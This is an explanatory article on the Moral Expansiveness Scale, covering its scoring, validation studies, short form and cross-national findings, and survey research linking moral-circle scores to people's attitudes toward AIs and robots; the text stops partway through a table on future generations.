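# The Moral Expansiveness Scale and Survey Research on Moral Concern for AI

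## What does the Moral Expansiveness Scale measure, and how is it scored?

The Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES) is a questionnaire that measures how many kinds of beings and things a person has moral concern for, and how much concern they have for each. The respondent sorts 30 entities, from a family member to a rose bush, into four zones, and the placements add up to a score between 0 and 90. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced the scale because psychology had no established measure of an idea that historians and philosophers had long discussed. A ten-entity short form, the MESx, followed in 2018. Researchers at the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, later added robots and AIs to a shortened version and used it to study moral concern for AIs.

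### The moral circle

The scale is based on the idea of a moral circle, the boundary around the beings and things that a person or society treats as mattering morally. In 1869 the historian W. E. H. Lecky described human benevolence as a circle that takes in first the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. *The Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1981) opens with Lecky's passage. Singer argued that concern for others had spread from the family and tribe to the nation and race, and that people were beginning to recognise obligations to all human beings. He thought the circle should keep expanding until it included every being able to feel pleasure or pain.

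Psychologists adopted the moral circle to describe people's attitudes, without taking a position on where its boundary ought to lie. They first measured it by counting the entities people placed inside it. Laham (2009), in *Expanding the moral circle*, asked some participants which entities to include and others which to exclude. Those who chose which to exclude ended up with larger circles.

Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, used a version of the same task with 36 Australian students. Each student wrote an essay on how humans and animals are similar, then marked which of 26 listed animals they felt "morally obligated to show concern for". Their score was the number of animals they marked. Students whose essays likened animals to humans marked about 20 on average, compared with about 14 for those whose essays likened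 humans to animals.

A count of this kind can show differences between people, but it counts a faint sense of obligation the same as a deep one. Other researchers had asked for graded answers, but only about particular targets such as humanity as a whole or the natural world. In their review of the field, *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) describe the MES as an attempt to cover many kinds of entity and get a graded answer for each.

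### The task and the score

The scale's third design choice, after grading and range, is attention to personal sacrifice. The psychologist Susan Opotow had argued that including others morally means being willing to share resources with them and make sacrifices for them, so Crimston and colleagues wanted respondents to think about commitments as well as abstract worth.

The respondent first reads an introduction to the idea of moral circles and then the definitions of four zones:

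- **Inner circle (3 points).** These entities deserve the highest level of moral concern. The respondent has an obligation to ensure their welfare and feels personally responsible for their treatment.
- **Outer circle (2 points).** These entities deserve moderate concern. The respondent still cares about their treatment, but with much less obligation and responsibility.
- **Fringes of moral concern (1 point).** These entities deserve minimal concern, and the respondent has no obligation towards them.
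- **Outside the moral boundary (0 points).** These entities deserve no concern, and feeling any would be "extreme or nonsensical".

The respondent places each of the 30 entities in one zone. A zone can hold any number of them, including all or none. The researcher then adds up the points:

MES total = 3 × (entities in the inner circle) + 2 × (entities in the outer circle) + 1 × (entities on the fringes)

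A total of 90 therefore means that everything on the list, child molesters and bees included, sits in the inner circle.

In practice, the scale puts little emphasis on personal sacrifice. The instructions in the first three studies of the 2016 paper used the word "sacrifice". Crimston and colleagues removed it starting with the fourth study because they were testing whether scores predict willingness to make sacrifices and did not want the two measures to overlap. The zone definitions still refer to obligation and responsibility, but respondents never report what they would give up.

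The format may also affect the answers. In *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022) showed participants a picture of concentric circles, and caution that such a picture may lead people to judge each entity relative to the others. Where someone puts a dolphin could then depend partly on what else is on the list. The researchers also note that there are only four zones, and that it is unclear how people would respond if there were more.

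### The usual order of concern

The 30 entities fall into ten categories of three, so each category can score from 0 to 9. The table gives the US list in the scale's own wording, with the average scores from Study 1 of the 2016 paper. Crimston and colleagues recruited the 117 US adults in that study through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

| Category | Entities | Mean (0–9) |
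|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner/spouse | 8.90 |
| In-group | American citizen, somebody from your neighborhood, co-worker | 6.40 |
| Revered | US President, US soldier, charity worker | 5.39 |
| Stigmatized | homosexual, mentally challenged individual, refugee | 5.35 |
| Out-group | foreign citizen, member of opposing political party, somebody with different religious beliefs | 4.52 |
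| High-sentience animals | chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 |
| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon National Park | 3.53 |
| Low-sentience animals | chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 |
| Plants | redwood tree, apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 |

(The first two studies had "parent" and "friend" in place of "family member" and "close friend". The Australian list swaps in the Prime Minister and Uluru.)

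The average total was 44.21, or about 1.5 points per entity. Every human category except villains scored above every non-human one, and villains scored below plants. The largest gap between adjacent categories separated family and friends from fellow citizens, neighbours and co-workers.

Nearly everyone gave family and friends the maximum score, but scores for animals and the environment varied widely. A person's total therefore depends mostly on how they rate the more distant entities.

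Crimston and colleagues removed anyone who rated villains above family or in-group members, because they took this as a sign that the person wasn't engaging with the task. This rule helps determine which groups rank at the top and bottom of this order, but its effect can only have been small, since the rule and the attention checks together removed nine of 126 people.

Kirkland and colleagues later gave the full scale to 6,665 participants at universities in 36 countries and found a similar average total, 45.93. Other research has also found a preference for the near over the far. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that adults across cultures care mostly about family and friends and less about out-groups and animals.

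### Correlation, share of variance and Cronbach's alpha

Research with the MES relies on a few statistics that are worth explaining once.

A correlation, written *r*, shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). A correlation alone cannot show that one thing causes the other. In Study 1, the total score correlated at .78 with concern for high-sentience animals, so people with high totals tended to place those animals near the centre. The correlation with concern for family and friends was only .15. Almost everyone cares greatly about family, so concern for them differs little between high and low scorers.

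Variance measures how much scores differ from person to person. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variance they have in common. A correlation of .78 corresponds to about 61%, and a correlation of .30, which is more typical of survey research on attitudes, to only 9%. Kirkland and colleagues found that about 4% of the variance in MES scores lay between countries and the other 96% between people in the same country, so knowing someone's nationality helps very little in guessing their score.

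Cronbach's alpha measures how well the items of a questionnaire hang together. For a scale with *k* items:

alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the rest, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum and alpha approaches 1. Researchers usually look for an alpha of at least .7 or .8, and the MES had an alpha of .92 in Study 1.

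But alpha also rises with the number of items, and a high value does not prove that a scale measures a single attitude. In the same study, concern for the out-group and concern for the environment correlated at only .15, although both count towards the same total score.

### Different circles, same total

Because the score is a sum, very different moral circles can produce the same number. Suppose Anna puts all 15 humans who are not villains in the inner circle and everything else outside the boundary. She scores 15 × 3 = 45. Ben puts the three relatives and friends in the inner circle, nine other entities in the outer circle and the remaining 18 on the fringes. He scores (3 × 3) + (9 × 2) + (18 × 1) = 45.

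Both totals are close to the average, but Anna recognises no obligation to any animal, while Ben excludes nothing. Ben's total would also be the same whether the nine entities in his outer circle were people or animals and landscapes.

Crimston and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an expansive moral world "could take multiple forms", and later studies support this. In *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers*, Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos compared people who valued nature above human out-groups with people who did the reverse. More than a third of participants valued nature more, and the two groups did not differ in total moral concern. In *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues looked for the same split among 7,443 students and 640,178 national survey respondents. According to the study's preprint, *Cross-Cultural Insights into Moral Expansiveness*, at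 least 25% valued nature more than humans and about 35% put humans first.

A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a moral circle closer to Singer's ideal. Someone who applied Singer's principle strictly would score 72, by putting the 18 humans and six animals in the inner circle and leaving out the plants and landscapes, which feel neither pleasure nor pain. To score 90, they would have to put the plants and landscapes in the inner circle too, giving the Grand Canyon, for example, the same concern as their own family.

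The scale also does not record respondents' reasons. Two respondents who give a coral reef the same placement earn the same points, even if one values the reef for its own sake and the other values it for the sake of the fish that live in it.

### The short form

In *Moral expansiveness short form*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) cut the list to one entity per category because thirty judgments take time. They gave the full scale to 143 US participants and ran a separate factor analysis on each category. Factor analysis is a technique for finding a common factor behind several answers, and an item's "loading" is its correlation with that factor.

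The MESx uses the entity with the highest loading in each category. Six of the ten are human: a family member, a fellow citizen, a charity or aid worker, a mentally challenged person, a person of a different religion and a murderer. The other four are a dolphin, a fish, an apple tree and an old-growth forest. The margin was wide in some categories and narrow in others. "Family member" had a loading of .76, against .43 for "close friend", while the villains had loadings of .95, .94 and .93.

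The ten-item version uses the same zones and points as the full scale, so its total runs from 0 to 30. Its alpha was .84, compared with .94 for all 30 items in the same sample. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the effect of shortening a test, also gives .84, so the loss of 20 items is about enough to explain the drop. The short and long totals correlated at .984, but Crimston and colleagues point out that this figure is inflated because the ten shared answers count towards both totals.

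The researchers then randomly assigned a new sample of 518 US adults to complete either the MESx or the full scale. The average scores for the ten MESx entities add up to about 17 out of 30, or 57% of the maximum. The equivalent total on the full scale was about 46.6 out of 90, or 52%. In nine of the ten categories, the MESx entity scored higher than the category as a whole did on the full scale. "Murderer", for instance, averaged 0.71 out of 3, against 0.46 for villains in general. Multiplying a MESx score by three therefore does not give a reliable estimate of a full MES score.

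### The dropped objects category

The MES originally had an eleventh category, "objects", which included rocks. Crimston and colleagues dropped it after the first study because most participants struggled to think about the moral standing of objects and the items had low internal consistency, with an alpha of .54. The participants' difficulty was probably the more important reason, since the researchers kept the "revered" category, which had an alpha of .61.

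After that decision, the list contained only humans, animals, plants and natural places. Neither the MES nor the MESx includes a robot, an AI or any other manufactured thing.

The trouble with rocks is weak evidence about how people would have responded to machines. According to the 2018 review, people are more likely to grant moral concern to an entity when they perceive a mind in it, with a capacity for pain, pleasure or fear. They have little reason to perceive one in a rock, but they might in a machine that talks. Because the published forms don't include AIs, a person who cares deeply about them and a person who finds the idea absurd can give identical answers and get the same score.

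## How well does a score predict what people do?

People with higher MES scores are somewhat more willing to help distant people, animals and landscapes, though most of the evidence concerns what people say they would do. That evidence comes mainly from six studies that Crimston and colleagues published in 2016. The first established the usual order of concern, and the other five tested whether scores predict willingness to help.

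### Policy choices, donations and self-sacrifice

In each of the five tests, Crimston and colleagues compared the MES with rival measures. They first calculated how much of the variance in people's willingness to help could be explained by the rival measures alone, then added the MES and recorded the increase. An increase means that the MES measures something that the rival measures don't.

Study 2 tested the MES against three other questionnaires, with 119 US participants after exclusions. One measured how much weight people give to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity when they judge right and wrong. Another measured how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image, and the third covered "universalism" values such as equality and protecting the environment. None of these correlated with the MES more strongly than .36.

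The participants then chose between policies, for example protecting the world's old-growth forests or preventing another US recession. They also rated how likely they were to donate a kidney to various people, including a refugee and a convicted murderer, and to give part of an inheritance to animal and environmental charities.

In Study 3, 289 participants imagined a dictator who plans to kill a group but will spare it if someone volunteers to die instead. For each of eight groups, from the people of their hometown to ants, they said how many members would have to be at risk before they would volunteer. Studies 4 and 5 used the same task.

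| Study | People analysed | Outcome | Correlation with MES | Variance added by MES (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 119 | Policy priorities: distant humans | .42 | 8 |
| 2 | 119 | Policy priorities: animals and environment | .44 | 8 |
| 2 | 119 | Donating a kidney | .25 | 4 |
| 2 | 119 | Donating money to non-human causes | .35 | 3 |
| 3 | 289 | Sacrificing one's life | .25 | 2 |
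| 4 | 91 | Sacrificing one's life | .27 | 5 |
| 5 | 87 | Sacrificing one's life | .23 | 5 |
| 6 | 89 | Joining a letter-writing campaign | .29 | 7 |

(The last figure is approximate, because the outcome in Study 6 was a yes or a no.)

In Study 3, the MES added its 2 points after accounting for 17 other measures, including empathy and a sense of connection to nature. Its standardised coefficient (beta) was .16, meaning that a person one standard deviation higher on the MES was .16 of a standard deviation more willing to die for others, with the other measures held constant. Identification with all humanity, a measure of how close someone feels to people everywhere, had the same beta. The advantage of the MES was that it correlated positively with willingness to die for all eight groups, although the correlation for ants (.11) fell just short of statistical significance.

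Study 4 measured mind perception by asking participants to rate how capable each of the 30 entities on the MES was of feeling pain and fear. Participants who gave higher ratings tended to have higher MES scores, but the correlation was only .30. The ratings did not predict self-sacrifice (.06). In Study 5, MES scores correlated at .33 with seeing the entities as warm and at .16 with a general sense of social responsibility. Neither significantly predicted self-sacrifice once the analysis included MES scores.

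These comparisons give the MES one advantage, because chimpanzees, redwood trees and coral reefs appear both on its list and in the self-sacrifice task. Part of the finding is therefore that people who say they care about chimpanzees also say they would do more for them. Most of the rival measures lack this advantage because they mention no particular entity.

### Two tests of actual behaviour

Study 6 gave people a chance to support an animal rights campaign. Its participants were first-year psychology students at an Australian university, about 80% of them women, and 89 remained after exclusions. While they filled in the questionnaire, an experimenter handed them a note about the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals. Afterwards they could read about its campaign to have a chimpanzee called Tommy recognised as a legal person, and could write a message of support.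 They earned no extra course credit for writing, and the researchers warned them that the campaign's success might disrupt animal farming.

MES scores correlated at .29 with joining the campaign. With the rival measures held constant, the odds of joining were about 6% higher for each additional MES point. A student who scored one standard deviation (11.55 points) higher therefore had roughly double the odds of joining, which is the difference between an even chance and about two in three.

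Of all the validation studies, this one comes closest to testing support for a new kind of moral patient, an entity that can be wronged and is owed moral consideration for its own sake. But the study is small, and the result is only just significant at the conventional .05 level. The *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship, was .041. The confidence interval for a difference of one standard deviation runs from no change in the odds to more than a tripling.

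The study's design may also have strengthened the link between scores and actions. While students were still answering questions, they received a note that described the campaign as "an important cause that has motivated the current research". Some may have adjusted their answers about animals, including where they placed a chimpanzee, to fit the campaign.

*The developmental origins of moral concern* (Neldner, Crimston and colleagues, 2018) reports a second test, in which 151 children aged 4 to 10 sorted 24 pictures into three circles, for things they cared about a lot, a little or not at all. Each child then received six stickers and could put some in a box for other children who might not get any.

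With age held constant, average concern across all the pictures did not significantly predict how many stickers a child gave away (*r* = .09). The stickers were for other children, and concern for humans other than villains did predict giving (*r* = .17, *p* = .042). Concern for other living things had almost no relationship with giving (*r* = .02). These correlations are weak, and the difference between .17 and .09 could be chance.

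### Is moral expansiveness one trait?

A single total score makes most sense if people who have more concern for one kind of entity also have more concern for the others. In Study 1 of the 2016 paper, this was only partly true. Concern for plants correlated with concern for the environment at .78, and concern for high-sentience animals correlated with concern for low-sentience animals at .81. But concern for the environment correlated only weakly with concern for the out-group (.15) and for villains (−.13).

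The full set of correlations shows two clusters. The in-group, revered, stigmatized and out-group categories correlate with one another at .64 on average, and so do the four non-human categories. Correlations between the two clusters average only .30. Summing the categories in each cluster with equal weights would give human and non-human scores that correlate at about .41 and share 17% of their variance. There seems to be some general tendency to care widely, but concern for people and concern for the rest of nature are largely separate. Villains fit neither cluster well. Concern for them correlates at .42 with concern for the out-group and is nearly unrelated to concern for animals or plants.

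Kirkland and colleagues list their reliance on an overall score as a weakness of their study, because it hides which entities people care about. For example, an overall score wouldn't show that someone valued nature above human out-groups, as Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos found more than a third of participants did.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, replace the total score with a measure of how steeply concern falls with distance from the self. They argue that moral circle theory has Western roots and focuses on how far the boundary of concern extends. In the Chinese tradition they describe, obligation spreads from the self like ripples in a lake, weakening with distance. They asked 301 Chinese participants to rate the scale's 18 human targets, with some wording adapted, and subtracted average concern for people on the fringes from average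 concern for the inner circle.

Zhao and colleagues' factor analysis suggests that even concern for humans has several parts. It produced four factors, with correlations between them from −.09 to .68. But they examined a four-factor solution to match the scale's four zones, which weakens this evidence. Their new score also correlated at −.89 with concern for people on the fringes, so it adds little information beyond that.

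Crimston and colleagues allowed for this from the start, writing that moral expansiveness can take several forms. They thought these differences might help predict decisions about humans as opposed to non-humans. In their paper on the short form, they add that the ten categories are not statistically distinct dimensions. This is a reasonable defence of using the total score to summarise several attitudes. It also implies that anyone predicting how a person will treat a particular kind of entity should look first at that person's answers about similar entities.

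### How the short form performs

The ten-item MESx predicts roughly the same things as the full scale. In the experiment that randomly assigned 518 US adults to one of the two versions, willingness to die for others correlated at .27 with the MESx and .24 with the full scale. Putting the needs of distant humans ahead of national interests correlated at .19 with the MESx and .31 with the full scale.

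The full scale had the higher correlation on five of the six measures in the comparison. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with about 260 people in each group, only a difference of around .15 or more would have been. The data therefore don't rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

Scores on the short form (MESx) are less closely related to political views than scores on the full scale. On the full scale, people scored lower the more economically conservative (*r* = −.25) or socially conservative (*r* = −.18) they were. On the MESx the correlations were −.08 and −.11, and neither was significant. Crimston and colleagues think this is because the short form leaves out politically charged entities such as refugees, terrorists and national leaders. But Song, Klebl and Bastian (2023), in *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self*, found small but significant correlations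 between the MESx and economic conservatism in a US sample (−.15) and an Australian one (−.16).

A score should also stay fairly stable if it describes a lasting trait. Crimston and colleagues gave the MESx to 584 US adults and, five weeks later, got usable second answers from 307 of them. The two sets of scores correlated at .61, which the researchers call moderate. On average, someone who scored one standard deviation above the mean at first would be only about .6 above it five weeks later. Crimston and colleagues suggest that moral concern may depend partly on context, but the MESx uses ten coarse ratings, so random error could also have lowered the correlation considerably. They did not retest the full scale in either paper.

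Internal consistency also varies between samples. The MESx had an alpha of .84 in the sample Crimston and colleagues used to develop it. Song and colleagues found .76 among 288 Australian students but only .58 among 197 US adults, well below the usual minimum.

The short form's other results were what its designers hoped for. Scores were unrelated to self-esteem, extraversion and emotional stability, and correlated at only .09 with the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good.

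### Differences within and between countries

Much of this evidence comes from Americans recruited online. Five of the six studies in 2016 and both main studies of the short form used participants from Mechanical Turk, who were not a representative sample of Americans. The average score can also differ a good deal between samples. It was 44 in Study 1 and 54 in Study 2, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so neither figure is a good benchmark for the population.

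Kirkland and colleagues studied university participants in 36 countries to find out whether people have smaller moral circles where social ties are weak. The participants were mostly young, with an average age of 21.6, and came disproportionately from richer countries. Within countries, people who trusted others more had higher scores. People who saw a wide gap between rich and poor had lower scores, as did those who thought the social fabric was breaking down.

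All of these effects were small. Each additional unit of trust was associated with a score 0.88 points higher on the 90-point scale, and each additional unit of perceived wealth gap with a score 0.53 points lower, compared with a standard deviation of 13.2 points. Age, gender, social status and political views, together with national measures such as wealth and democracy, explained only about 2% of the variance.

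Differences between countries were harder to explain. In 2016, Crimston and colleagues suggested that moral expansiveness might rise with a country's gross domestic product, because people whose basic needs are met can attend to more distant entities. Kirkland and colleagues found no such relationship when they analysed income per head alongside the other national measures. Neither average trust nor measured income inequality directly predicted a country's average score. Because the study measured each person only once, it can't show whether trust widens the moral circle or a wide circle makes people more trusting.

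### Experiments on awe

Experiments can test whether an experience changes people's scores. Song and colleagues studied awe because it can make people feel part of something larger than themselves. In their two surveys, people who often felt awe scored higher on the MESx, with correlations of .26 in the US and .17 in Australia. In the Australian survey, the link was no longer significant once they controlled for how compassionate people were.

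They then tried to induce awe in three experiments. In the first, 167 Australian students watched videos of tornadoes and other destructive weather, slow-motion drops of coloured water, or a man making a wooden countertop. In the second, 213 US adults saw either sweeping landscapes from the BBC series *Planet Earth* or a man explaining trail markers in a forest. The awe-inspiring videos produced awe, but moral concern did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment. In the second, the difference was .13 of a standard deviation. People who reported more awe also reported more concern, but people who are easily awed may simply care more widely.

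In the third experiment, about half of 125 Australian students put on a virtual reality headset and saw the Earth from space while a Sigur Rós song played. The others looked at a model globe and counted its lines of latitude and longitude. The headset group reported half a standard deviation more moral concern (*p* = .006). Across all three experiments, with 505 participants in total, the pooled effect was .26 of a standard deviation (confidence interval .05 to .47).

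It is unclear how much of this was due to awe, because only one group wore a headset and the novelty of virtual reality could have contributed. All three experiments also used altered versions of the MES, in which participants rated their concern for each entity from 1 to 7. The third used a shortened list of 16 entities, with no villains. These ratings measure a feeling more than a sense of obligation, and Song and colleagues collected them straight after the experience and did not check later whether the extra concern lasted.

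## Does a wide moral circle go with concern for AIs?

People with higher MES scores tend to show slightly more concern for AIs. The main evidence is one survey, reported in Pauketat and Anthis (2022), *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, which gave US adults a version of the MES that included robots and AIs, along with seven measures of their attitudes to AIs. The MES total shared at most 9% of its variance with any of these measures.

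The survey predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Participants answered questions about AIs "that exist in 2021", and Pauketat and Anthis announced the paper's publication in July 2022. On average, participants used a robot or AI, or read or watched something about one, only a few times a year.

### A scale with robots and AIs on it

Pauketat and Anthis recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. After they removed 17 who failed an attention check, 283 remained. The average age was 34, 60% were women, and the group leaned liberal.

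Their version of the MES had 12 entities. Ten came from the original list, one from each category: a family member, a neighbour, a charity worker, a refugee, a person of a different religion, a murderer, a chimpanzee, a chicken, an apple tree and a coral reef. The other two were "robot" and "AI". With the usual zones and points, totals run from 0 to 36. The average was 17.29 and alpha was .80.

The average total gives little idea of how people rated AIs, because the two new items contribute at most 6 of the 36 points. Someone could put robots and AIs outside the moral boundary and still score 30.

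The order of the questions may also have affected the results. Before reaching the MES, participants had said whether "artificial beings always count for less than humans" and how much respect, fear or disgust they felt towards AIs. Some may then have placed robots and AIs in a zone that matched those answers.

### Correlations between the MES and attitudes to AIs

In 2016, Crimston and colleagues used the MES to predict people's willingness to help. Pauketat and Anthis used it as one of nine outcomes that they tried to explain with people's traits, beliefs and emotions. They didn't use MES scores to predict the other eight outcomes, so their study can't show whether knowing someone's MES score would improve a forecast of their attitudes to AIs, given what else is known about them. They do report how the outcomes correlate with one another.

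One of these outcomes, scope of justice, is the range of entities a person thinks fairness applies to. Participants responded to three statements, such as "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too". Pauketat and Anthis reversed the scores, so a higher number means the person excludes AIs more.

| Outcome | Correlation with MES | Variance shared with MES | Correlation with scope of justice |
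|---|---|---|---|
| Current mind perception (how well today's AIs can think and feel) | .08 | 0.6% | −.41 |
| Future mind perception (the same for future AIs) | .16 | 2.6% | −.58 |
| Current sentience value (whether today's AIs' feelings are worth as much as human feelings) | .24 | 5.8% | −.59 |
| Future sentience value (the same for future AIs) | .25 | 6.3% | −.77 |
| Scope of justice (excluding AIs from fairness) | −.26 | 6.8% | – |
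| AI rights activism (willingness to join campaigns) | .24 | 5.8% | −.80 |
| AI policy support (for example, a ban on cruel treatment) | .30 | 9.0% | −.81 |
| Donation to charity | .17 | 2.9% | −.15 |

All the correlations with the MES are small but in the expected direction, and all except the one with current mind perception are statistically significant. If scores on both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of .30 would mean that about 60% of people in the top half on the MES were also in the top half on AI policy support, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Scope of justice predicts policy support much better. With its correlation of −.81, about 80% of the half of people who exclude AIs least would be in the top half on policy support.

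Random error in people's answers weakens correlations, but it can't explain much of this gap. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. For scope of justice, that gives −.26/√(.80 × .91), or about −.30.

The two AI items in the MES have the opposite effect. Someone who thinks fairness applies to AIs will probably place them further in, which raises that person's total. Suppose the two items together had a standard deviation of 1.4 points and correlated at −.5 with scope of justice. The standard deviation of the total was 4.78, so these items would contribute −.5 × 1.4/4.78, or about −.15 of the −.26. The 1.4 and −.5 are invented, but they show that more than half of the correlation could come from two of the 12 entities. The link between concern for AIs and concern for the other entities may therefore be even weaker than the table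 suggests.

The contrast with scope of justice is probably somewhat exaggerated, though, because the questions on fairness, activism and policy all asked people how much they agreed with statements about AIs, using similar sliders. Similar questions tend to get similar answers, and the MES uses a sorting task instead.

### Different predictors

Pauketat and Anthis also tested which personal characteristics predict each outcome. They started with demographic variables such as age, income and political views, then added 16 psychological measures in five groups. The final model had 30 variables and explained 70% of the variance in scope of justice, 66% in activism and 63% in policy support, but only 17% in MES scores.

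The 17% figure overstates the relationship, because with 282 people in the analysis, even 30 columns of random numbers would be expected to explain about 11% of the variance. Adjusted for the number of variables, the figures are 7% for the MES and 66% for scope of justice.

The table shows the standardised coefficients for the predictors that matter most. A negative number in the last column means less exclusion of AIs. Each coefficient comes from the step at which Pauketat and Anthis added that predictor.

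| Predictor | MES | Scope of justice |
|---|---|---|
| Substratism | −.18 | .48 |
| Techno-animism | .02 | −.38 |
| Science fiction fan identity | .07 | −.36 |
| Positive emotions towards AIs | .08 | −.29 |
| Global citizenship | .23 | −.16 |
| Abstract thinking | .19 | .00 |

Substratism is prejudice against artificial beings because they are not made of biological material. In *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, Pauketat (2021) compares it with speciesism, which gives beings different moral worth according to their species. Substratism was the strongest predictor of excluding AIs from fairness. Its link with the MES was much weaker and was not significant after Pauketat and Anthis corrected for the number of tests.

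Techno-animism is the belief that technological objects can have a spirit or life force. The survey measured it with three statements, including "The boundaries between humanity, nature, and technology are vague and interchangeable". People who agreed were much less likely to exclude AIs, but their moral circles were no wider overall. The same was true of people who identified as science fiction fans. The pattern was similar for positive emotions, measured as the average of respect, admiration, compassion, awe and excitement.

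The MES had different predictors. People scored higher if they felt a responsibility to the wider world (global citizenship) or tended to describe actions in abstract terms, for instance by calling eating "getting nutrition" instead of "chewing and swallowing". Abstract thinking was unrelated to scope of justice, and global citizenship no longer significantly predicted it after correction.

Part of the 70% comes from overlap between the questions. Someone who agrees that artificial beings always count for less than humans has nearly answered whether fairness applies to those beings. But even before substratism was added to the model, demographics, attitudes to the future, abstract thinking, support for social hierarchy and science fiction fandom together explained more of the variance in scope of justice (24%) than in MES scores (7%).

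Research in Japan partly supports the techno-animism result. Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, asked 3,781 people in the US and Japan how acceptable it was to mistreat a robot, for example by firing a pellet gun at it. Japanese participants objected more, by about half a standard deviation. Within Japan, people who thought more animistically objected more strongly. In the US, the main link was with anthropocentrism, the view that humans are the centre of the world, and people who held it objected less.

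Pauketat and Anthis, by contrast, found a strong effect of techno-animism among Americans in their survey, but the two studies used different measures. Ikari and colleagues asked about objects in general (for example, whether a handmade object takes on part of its maker's soul) and combined the answers with a measure of anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in non-human things. Pauketat and Anthis asked specifically about technology, and found that anthropomorphism on its own did little to predict scope of justice. Among Americans, beliefs about machines may matter more than a general tendency to see life in objects.

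### Robots, AIs and apple trees

A factor analysis of the same survey suggests that concern for AIs is partly separate from the rest of the moral circle. Pauketat and Anthis analysed 38 items from all the outcomes except donations, and a six-factor solution fit best.

Seven of the 12 MES entities formed one factor, which Pauketat and Anthis call "comfortable expansion": the neighbour, the person of a different religion, the charity worker, the refugee, the murderer, the chimpanzee and the chicken. These seven had loadings from .43 to .78 on this factor, while robots and AIs had loadings of only .13 and .16.

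Robots and AIs instead formed a factor the researchers call "novel expansion" with apple trees (loadings of .46 for apple trees, .37 for AIs and .35 for robots). The two AI items loaded slightly higher (.39 and .37) on another factor, made up mainly of the questions on fairness, activism and policy. So people's placement of AIs was tied at least as closely to their views on AI rights as to their placement of trees. Family members and coral reefs didn't belong clearly to any factor.

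It isn't obvious why apple trees should be grouped with AIs. Few people think either is sentient, meaning able to have positive and negative experiences, so those who include them may have some other reason. They may also just tend to give high ratings. The loadings are low, and the one for robots only just reached the researchers' cut-off of .35, so the grouping is tentative and could easily change with a new sample.

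Based on these results, Pauketat and Anthis recommend scope of justice, activism and policy support as measures for research on AI rights, and moral expansiveness and donations for research on individuals' moral circles.

### Clusters, donations and generations

Some of the survey's results support a link between a wide moral circle and concern for AIs. Pauketat and Anthis used a cluster analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar answers. One group of 63 participants felt positively about AIs, saw more mind in them, supported their rights more and had higher MES scores than the others. A group of 110 showed the opposite pattern on every measure, and another 110 fell in between.

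This result is less independent of the correlations than it looks, because MES scores were among the data used to form the groups, along with seven AI measures and people's emotions towards AIs. Even a weak correlation would therefore tend to give the most AI-friendly group a higher average MES score. The number of groups was also a judgment call, since one statistical test favoured two and another favoured eight. Pauketat and Anthis describe the grouping as a gradient more than a set of distinct types.

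The donation task measured behaviour. Participants received a $2 bonus and could give any part of it to one of five organisations. Two, Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund, work on animals and conservation. The other three were the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Pauketat and Anthis included for their connection to the long-term future or to AI. The average gift was 29 cents.

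Of all the outcomes, donations had the highest correlation with MES scores, at .17, but the correlation for scope of justice was almost as strong, at −.15. The animal and wildlife groups received the most donations, and the strongest predictor of giving was a diet that restricts animal products. The result fits earlier evidence that people with wide moral circles do more for animals, but it can't show that they would give money to help AIs.

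Pauketat and Anthis suggest, more hopefully, that concern might carry over from animals to AIs or the other way round, because people who gave money, mostly to animal causes, also tended to exclude AIs less and support AI policies more. The correlations are consistent with this, but all are .15 or below, and a survey taken at one time can't show concern moving from one target to another.

Younger generations were more favourable to AIs on six of the seven AI measures, all except current mind perception, but MES scores did not differ significantly between generations (*p* = .324). On the 1-to-5 measure of policy support, for example, the average was 2.68 for Generation Z, 2.63 for millennials, 2.20 for Generation X and 1.81 for baby boomers. The MES averages, in the same order, were 17.65, 17.08, 17.90 and 15.86.

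So younger participants' greater openness to AIs doesn't seem to have come from wider moral circles in general. But the comparison was exploratory and included only 22 baby boomers. Their average MES score was more than a third of a standard deviation below Generation Z's, and a larger survey might confirm that gap.

### Other studies with AIs on the scale

Few other researchers have put AIs on the MES. In a 2021 overview of measures, Pauketat gives robots and whole brain emulations (computer simulations of a person's brain) as examples of entities studied with Laham's checklist, but gives only people, animals, plants and natural places as examples for the MES.

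One later paper, *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024), does report how people placed technology. It is about longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations matters as much as that of people alive today. In its first study, 693 people sorted 30 entities into the usual four zones. Three of the entities represented technology and AI, and four represented people living between 100 and 100,000 years from now.

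| Group of entities | Average placement (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Family and in-group | 2.86 |
| Out-groups | 1.57 |
| Nature and animals | 1.56 |
| Future people | 1.02 |
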